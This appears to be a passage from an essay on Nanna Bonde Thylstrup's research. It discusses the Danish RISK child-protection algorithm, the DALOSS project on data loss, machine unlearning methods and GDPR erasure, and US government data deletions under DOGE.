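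These are good reasons to want records of models as well as of datasets, but they don't show that data cannot be followed. Peng and colleagues traced DukeMTMC through the research literature and established that it was still used after it was withdrawn, and Exposing.ai does much the same for other image collections. Records cannot show how much one person's photograph contributed to a model, or remove that contribution. The laboratory could remove it by retraining the model from scratch without the photograph, but this takes a lot of computing for a large model, and researchers in machine unlearning are looking for methods that need less. So the claim is right about withdrawing one person's data from a trained model but too strong about following whole datasets.

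### Which citizens' data goes into a model

The fourth article, *Citizens’ data afterlives* (Ratner and Thylstrup, 2024; in print 2025), tests these ideas on people at work. Between 2021 and 2023, Helene Ratner of Aarhus University and Thylstrup studied a Danish research project called RISK by interviewing its members and reading its papers. AI REUSE, Datafied Living and the Velux Foundations supported the work.

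RISK's researchers wanted to know whether an algorithm could help social workers judge reports that a child might be in danger. Danish municipalities must assess each report within 24 hours. The team used all 173,044 reports in the national register from April 2016 to December 2017, which concerned 90,644 children, together with child protection records from before and after. One data scientist valued the data's completeness. The registers did not record maltreatment itself, so the team instead predicted whether the authorities would place the child outside the home within the following year. They developed the model on 70 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest.

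Ratner and Thylstrup describe three "afterlives", or new uses, for the citizens' records. Some became the model's ground truth, the examples the team used to train and test it. Others served only to check the finished model against different signs of harm, and a third group to check it for unfairness.

Law, advice from social workers and guesswork all affected which records the team put into the model and which it used to check the predictions. The team asked a partner municipality what its staff looked at when a report arrived, then searched the registers for equivalents. The junior data scientist added the parents' age at the child's birth largely because it seemed obvious to him. The team left health records out of the model because a municipality could not legally have used a tool that relied on them, but it did use records of fractures, mental illness and damaged teeth to check the predictions.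 A fracture is in one respect better evidence than a placement, because it depends less on a social worker's decision.

The team also left ethnicity and gender out of the model, then used them to test its results, because other variables might be acting as proxies for them. Evaluating the smaller model therefore required additional data that the model itself did not use, including citizens' health records, which the team had also excluded.

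Therese Moreau, a bachelor's student outside the team, found the algorithm's most serious fault. When she tested it, a report of sexual abuse gave a two-year-old a risk score of 7, a ten-year-old 9 and a twelve-year-old 10. Authorities place older children outside the home more often, and the model had learned from this to score older children as though they were in greater danger. The team responded by ranking children only against others of the same age, so that the highest-risk tenth contains a tenth of the newborns, a tenth of the one-year-olds and so on.

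The tool still needs a child's age to choose the comparison group, so Ratner and Thylstrup aren't quite right to describe the new rule as removing the trace that age had left. The rule also assumes that the same share of children is at high risk at every age. If babies are in more danger than nine-year-olds, the ranking won't show it.

The case gives the theory of entanglement mixed support. Social workers' past decisions passed into the model unnoticed, and deleting a variable such as ethnicity did not guarantee removing its influence. But the team could list the variables, exclude some and correct the effect of one, which would be hard to explain if data and model were as inseparable as the 2022 article suggests. RISK used orderly national registers and a limited set of variables, so an image model trained on millions of internet photographs might be much harder to correct.

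Ratner and Thylstrup draw a different contrast, between the Danish team's restraint and the technology industry's desire for ever more data. The contrast calls for some caution because it draws on one project, and the interviews they quote are with three of its members, who were explaining their own choices under public scrutiny. The restraint also did not make the tool usable, because doubts about its legality led the researchers to give up testing it on real cases.

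## The data loss project and the return to the University of Copenhagen

In her work on machine learning, Thylstrup asked why data is so hard to withdraw once somebody has used it. Her current project also looks at the reverse problem, that data disappears all the time, often when people still want it. The project is called "Data loss: the politics of disappearance, destruction and dispossession in digital societies" (DALOSS).

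CBS announced the grant in November 2022, when Thylstrup still worked there. Mengers (2022), in *New research will tell us more about what losing data means*, put it at about 15 million Danish kroner, or roughly two million euros. It is a European Research Council Starting Grant, for researchers who finished their PhDs two to seven years earlier. Thylstrup now runs the project from the University of Copenhagen. According to the grant record in GSI's *Data loss* (2023), the project runs from 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028.

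Copenhagen Business School's *Associate Professor Nanna Bonde Thylstrup receives ERC grant* describes a planned team of four: Thylstrup, a PhD student and two postdocs. The University of Copenhagen's *News* (2026) shows that she had filled the posts by late May 2024. Esmée Colbourne is the PhD student, and Frederik Schade and Katie Mackinnon are the postdocs. Louis Ravn joined as a research assistant and has since become a PhD candidate in Amsterdam. Louise Amoore, who co-wrote the 2022 article on data reuse, is one of five advisers. The others are Geoffrey Bowker of the University of California, Irvine, Taina Bucher of Oslo, Orit Halpern of Dresden and Niels Brügger of Aarhus.

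### Who decides what counts as a loss

Thylstrup traces the project to her doctorate. While mapping how institutions turn books into files, she noticed how much they never digitized and wondered how they had decided what to leave out. She told Mengers that researchers know a good deal about how data accumulates but very little about what it means to lose it. People delete emails every day and leave files behind when they change phones, even though they often hear that the internet never forgets.

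Thylstrup does not assume that losing data is bad. The same deletion can be disastrous for one person and trivial for another, so calling it a loss involves a judgment about what matters. Museums and libraries cannot keep everything, and a collection is often valuable because of what its curators left out. She therefore wants to know who gets to decide what people save and delete.

The official objective is more ambitious. According to *A new way to study data loss* on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, the project will demonstrate that loss is an integral part of digitization and big data. This is more interesting if it means that digital technology causes losses of its own than if it means only that every collection leaves something out, which is also true of paper. For example, a letter in a drawer needs no software, but a text file from 1988 may be unreadable because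 nobody maintains the program that opens it.

The project divides data loss into three forms, including disappearance and destruction. Disappearance covers losses that may be unintended. For example, a newspaper's link to an old report may stop working after a ministry reorganizes its website, which is called link rot. Destruction is deliberate, as when a municipality deletes a citizen's details because data protection law no longer allows it to keep them. Thylstrup also mentions the "Deleting Mette" affair, which concerned the Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen's deleted text messages.

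Dispossession happens when people lose control of material they made or that is about them. One example is GeoCities, where millions of people built home pages in the 1990s. Its owner, Yahoo, closed the American service in 2009, and users who had not saved their pages could recover them only if someone else had. Mackinnon has written about the end of GeoCities. The University of Copenhagen's *Data loss (DALOSS)* describes plans to study how social media communities build their own archives in response to such losses.

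The university describes the three forms as partly overlapping, and the closure of GeoCities could fall under any of them. Links to its pages broke, Yahoo removed the pages on purpose, and the people who had made them had no say. The division is still useful because researchers can use each form to ask a different question about the closure: what stopped working, who chose to delete the pages, and who had a claim to them.

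### Danish archives and dead links

The project's report to the EU, *Data loss*, published on CORDIS, covers June 2023 to November 2025. The team did fieldwork in Danish national and municipal archives and found that municipal employees had to make decisions about deletion while uncertain about the digital systems involved.

Schade (2024), in *State digitalization and the changing praxis of data destruction in public bureaucracies*, explains why destroying public records has become harder. Public offices have always destroyed records, usually under established rules and without controversy. Email, officials' use of WhatsApp and new concerns about privacy have unsettled those rules. A digital record may also exist in several copies, so deleting one doesn't necessarily get rid of the record, as throwing out the only paper file did. An office may have to give one copy to an archive for future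 historians and delete another to protect the person it describes.

The team also studied storage meant to last far longer than a hard disk, including microfilm, ceramic plates and engraved silicon. According to the report, people in this field use evolutionary metaphors that make some losses look natural. Saying that an old file format died out, for instance, makes it easy to forget that a company stopped supporting it or that an archive had no money to convert the files.

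To study link rot, the team assembled a pilot dataset of more than 200,000 data points from several web archives, mainly to test methods. The report gives no rate of loss. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) summarizes a much larger study from Old Dominion University, which took 27.3 million web addresses from the Wayback Machine, the archive's collection of saved pages, and found that about 65 per cent no longer worked in 2023.

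The Internet Archive also repeats its founder Brewster Kahle's estimates, some from the web's early days, that the average page lasts between 40 and 100 days. If every page had the same chance of disappearing each day and lasted 100 days on average, fewer than 3% would survive a year. Yet about a third of the addresses in the Old Dominion sample, which goes back to 1996, still worked. Such averages can mislead because many pages must disappear quickly while others last for decades.

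DALOSS could add to the Old Dominion research by comparing archives. The Old Dominion sample came from a single archive, so it could not include pages that archive had never found. A dead link also does not mean a page is lost if somebody has saved a copy. The DALOSS team wants to find out how the practices of different archives produce different patterns of loss, which a count of dead links cannot show. It plans to extend the analysis to international datasets.

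### Making a model forget

The report discusses machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's AI systems, so the team studied withdrawn datasets, interfaces and developers' documentation. It concluded that AI forgetting means "removing attention from content rather than deleting entirely", which is true of some unlearning methods but not others.

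A hypothetical library uses a model much simpler than a face recognition system. It predicts how many books a new reader will borrow each month by averaging the records of four current readers, who borrow 2, 4, 6 and 12 books. The prediction is 6. Ann, who borrows 12, asks the library to forget her.

In exact unlearning, the library deletes Ann's record and retrains the model from scratch. The new prediction is 4, the average of 2, 4 and 6, and Ann's record has no influence on it.

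Splitting the data reduces the computation needed to retrain a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Gogineni 2025) describes a method called SISA, in which developers divide the data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine the results. Suppose the library had put the readers who borrow 2 and 6 books in one shard and those who borrow 4 and 12 in the other. The two models predict 4 and 8, which again average 6. When Ann leaves, the library retrains only the second model. Both models now predict 4, so the combined prediction is 4. A different split could give a slightly different number, but Ann's data would still not affect it.

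SISA also divides each shard into slices and saves the model after adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last version trained without the deleted record. How much retraining this avoids depends on how many people request deletion. With ten equal shards, one request requires retraining on at most about a tenth of the data, but ten requests in ten different shards affect all ten models.

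In approximate unlearning, the developers adjust the existing model. The library might start from the prediction of 6 and train a little more on the three remaining readers. If each step takes the prediction halfway to 4, it goes to 5, then 4.5, then 4.25. Ann's record had raised the prediction by 2, and after three steps 0.25 of that, or an eighth, is left.

More steps would leave less of it but take more computing. *Position* (2025), a paper on unlearning and AI regulation, describes a three-way trade-off between how well a model forgets, how useful it remains and how much computing the method takes. The library knows that it is aiming for 4, but developers of a large model usually don't know what the retrained version would look like, because they chose the approximate method to avoid retraining.

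The DALOSS claim therefore fits approximate unlearning but not exact unlearning. In *Memory Undone*, Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) make a similar point more carefully, writing that deletion in machine learning often weakens or redistributes the influence of data without removing it completely. "Influence" is also a better word than "attention", because attention in a language model is a particular mechanism for weighing parts of the input, and approximate methods can change many other parts of the model.

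The report's wording better describes a simpler method, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving certain answers. The material stays in the model, but users don't see it. The team's conclusion may be right about current practice if the companies it studied rely mostly on filters and approximate methods. But the conclusion is too broad as a statement about what AI systems can forget.

Exact unlearning also has limits. Makovska and colleagues point out that a deletion has to reach every copy of the data and everything derived from it. Thylstrup raised this problem in her articles on datasets and reuse.

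### What erasure means in law

In the project's clearest statement on AI regulation, the report suggests that current rules may be insufficient because unlearning does not fully delete data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. But it does not define erasure for AI, as Tech Policy Press' *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* explains. People traditionally understood erasure as finding a record in a database and removing it.

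*The AI right to unlearn*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that retraining after every request would guarantee compliance at enormous cost, while cheaper methods often leave traces. In the library example, a prediction of 4 would satisfy the law, but nobody can be sure whether 4.25 would. The weakness in regulation is therefore narrower than the DALOSS report implies. A regulator could insist on exact unlearning, but would have to decide whether the benefit to one person justifies the expense. If it accepts approximate unlearning, it needs to limit what traces may remain and have a way to check for them.

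Unlearning can also harm people who did not request it. *Position* describes an "onion effect", in which removing some people's data from a model makes it easier to learn about others whose data remains. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi argue more generally that it is unclear whether the technical methods suit their stated ethical goals. For instance, someone who objects to a company using her photograph may not be satisfied with making its effect on the model very small.

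Much of the difficulty is unrelated to AI. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organizations handle erasure requests, and many raised concerns about missing or incomplete internal procedures, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026). The uncertainty that the DALOSS team found among Danish municipal employees seems to be part of a wider problem that better unlearning methods would not solve.

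### Governments that delete

Thylstrup's press essays are more openly political than the project's official aims. In "The World's Digital Memory Is at Risk", which *The New York Times* published on 21 June 2023, she worried mainly about companies. She wrote that few non-profit organizations or public digital libraries can work at the scale needed to democratize control of digital knowledge, and that public debate now depends on social media companies. *Lesezeichen*, a German note on the essay, describes it as a call for governments to do more to preserve collective memory. In a passage quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, she called data erasure at scale "always political" and said that technical fixes are not enough.

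After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, US agencies removed web pages and datasets on subjects including gender, diversity and public health. In March, Thylstrup and Mackinnon reported in *The Politics of Digital Erasure* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog, that about 2,000 datasets had disappeared from data.gov, the federal open data portal, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had removed terms such as "transgender" and "pregnant people" from its databases.

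They distinguish what visitors see from what remains on the servers. The distinction matters for the data.gov figure because the portal is mostly a catalogue of files that agencies keep elsewhere. A missing entry may mean that the agency destroyed the data, moved it or stopped listing it. Volunteers may also save a page but lose the database behind it. For example, a saved copy of the search page for the CDC's health statistics cannot run a new search.

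Thylstrup and Mackinnon want governments to document changes to their information systems, protect those systems during transitions of power, and preserve databases as well as web pages. The proposals are sensible, but Thylstrup and Mackinnon do not say who would enforce them against a government that wants the data gone.

On 11 April 2025, Thylstrup published her second *New York Times* essay, *Politicians Shouldn’t Get to Delete Inconvenient Facts*, with Richard Ovenden, head of the Bodleian Libraries at Oxford. Thylstrup and Ovenden (2025) accept that governments routinely update databases and websites, but think Americans were probably seeing deletion used as a political weapon on a large scale for the first time. In the extracts in Price (2025), *Op/Ed*, they add that a court order in February halted some deletions at the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration but probably saved only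 a small fraction of the deleted pages. They therefore call for much stronger legal safeguards.

They also write that "the record of government should endure, regardless of who holds power". This is hard to reconcile with Thylstrup's refusal to treat every loss as a problem, and European law requires public offices to delete some of what they hold. Her own project suggests a better rule, which is to discard records under published criteria, without considering whether they embarrass the current government. Archivists already discard many records this way. The objection to the American deletions is strongest where officials removed useful public information for political reasons and without such a procedure.

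### Data stifling and data storage

In May 2026, Thylstrup and four colleagues developed the American case into a theory in *Governing by dismantling* (Ravn, N'Diaye and colleagues, 2026). The paper, partly funded by DALOSS, studies the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. It introduces the term "data stifling" for deliberate changes to public data systems that damage knowledge, memory and people's lives, and describes three ways of doing this.

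The first is gaining access. For example, DOGE staff obtained permission to read, copy and alter data at the National Labor Relations Board. The second is merging, as when DOGE combined records from the Social Security Administration, the tax authority and the Department of Homeland Security to help find immigrants. The third is dismantling. DOGE gutted 18F, an agency that improved government software, and the government stopped producing some Census Bureau datasets.

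The term is too broad because it covers both merging databases, which lets officials know more about immigrants, and ending a survey, which leaves everyone knowing less. Ravn and colleagues reply that merging stifles privacy and the protection that separate databases gave people. That harm is real, but it differs from losing knowledge and needs a different remedy. Their article also relies heavily on news reports from early 2025. One described a plan to replace the Social Security Administration's old code within months, which is evidence that benefits were at risk, not that they were lost.

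The cancelled datasets are their strongest example. Volunteers can copy a file before an agency removes it, but nobody can recover figures for years when the agency did not collect them. Thylstrup had written earlier about a similar gap, the books that libraries never scanned.

Ravn and colleagues also show that the weakness in American record-keeping predates DOGE. In 2004 the National Archives saved 75 million pages from 1,370 government domains. It stopped in 2008, citing limited resources and a strict reading of the law on federal records. Since then a voluntary partnership of libraries, universities and the Internet Archive has saved government websites at the end of each presidential term. Their work is valuable, but Ravn and colleagues point out that volunteer labour is an unstable basis for a country's public record.

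The part on merging draws on a 2025 article about data storage that Thylstrup wrote with Matthew Archer and Ravn. Governments and companies often describe separate databases as "silos" that they ought to break down. Archer, Ravn and Thylstrup examine who gains from joining databases, including Palantir, which sells software for this to security agencies and calls its systems "interoperable to the core". Thylstrup had already questioned interoperability in her work on Europeana, where a shared format for museum records helps people find paintings. The stakes are higher with tax and immigration records, because putting them in a shared format can help officials find people to deport.

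### Public and advisory work

Thylstrup discussed the American deletions on the Danish public radio programme *Prompt* on 24 April 2025. The programme covered the removal of material on women's rights and on Black Americans' military service, and whether this amounted to rewriting history as in George Orwell's *1984*. In an interview with Jordi Pérez for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, she spoke about the fragility of digital data and the political and ethical questions that its loss raises. She also appeared on the European Research Council's talk series and gave a keynote on data loss at a 2025 conference of web archive researchers.

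Thylstrup has advised the Danish National Archives, the Danish Royal Library, the Bodleian Libraries and the aid organization DanChurchAid on digitization and new technology, according to the University of Copenhagen. The National Archives and the Bodleian are also DALOSS partners, along with the Internet Archive. These ties gave the team access to the institutions it studies and a chance to influence their practice, but they also mean the team is not fully detached when it examines how those institutions decide what to keep.

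Thylstrup belongs to the editorial collective of Cambridge Forum on AI: Culture and Society, an open-access series. She also represents the humanities in the University of Copenhagen's Quantum Hub Network, where she studies the social and cultural side of quantum computing. Her public comments on AI concern data, deletion and accountability. The university's lists of her publications and press work include nothing on the risk of people losing control of AI.
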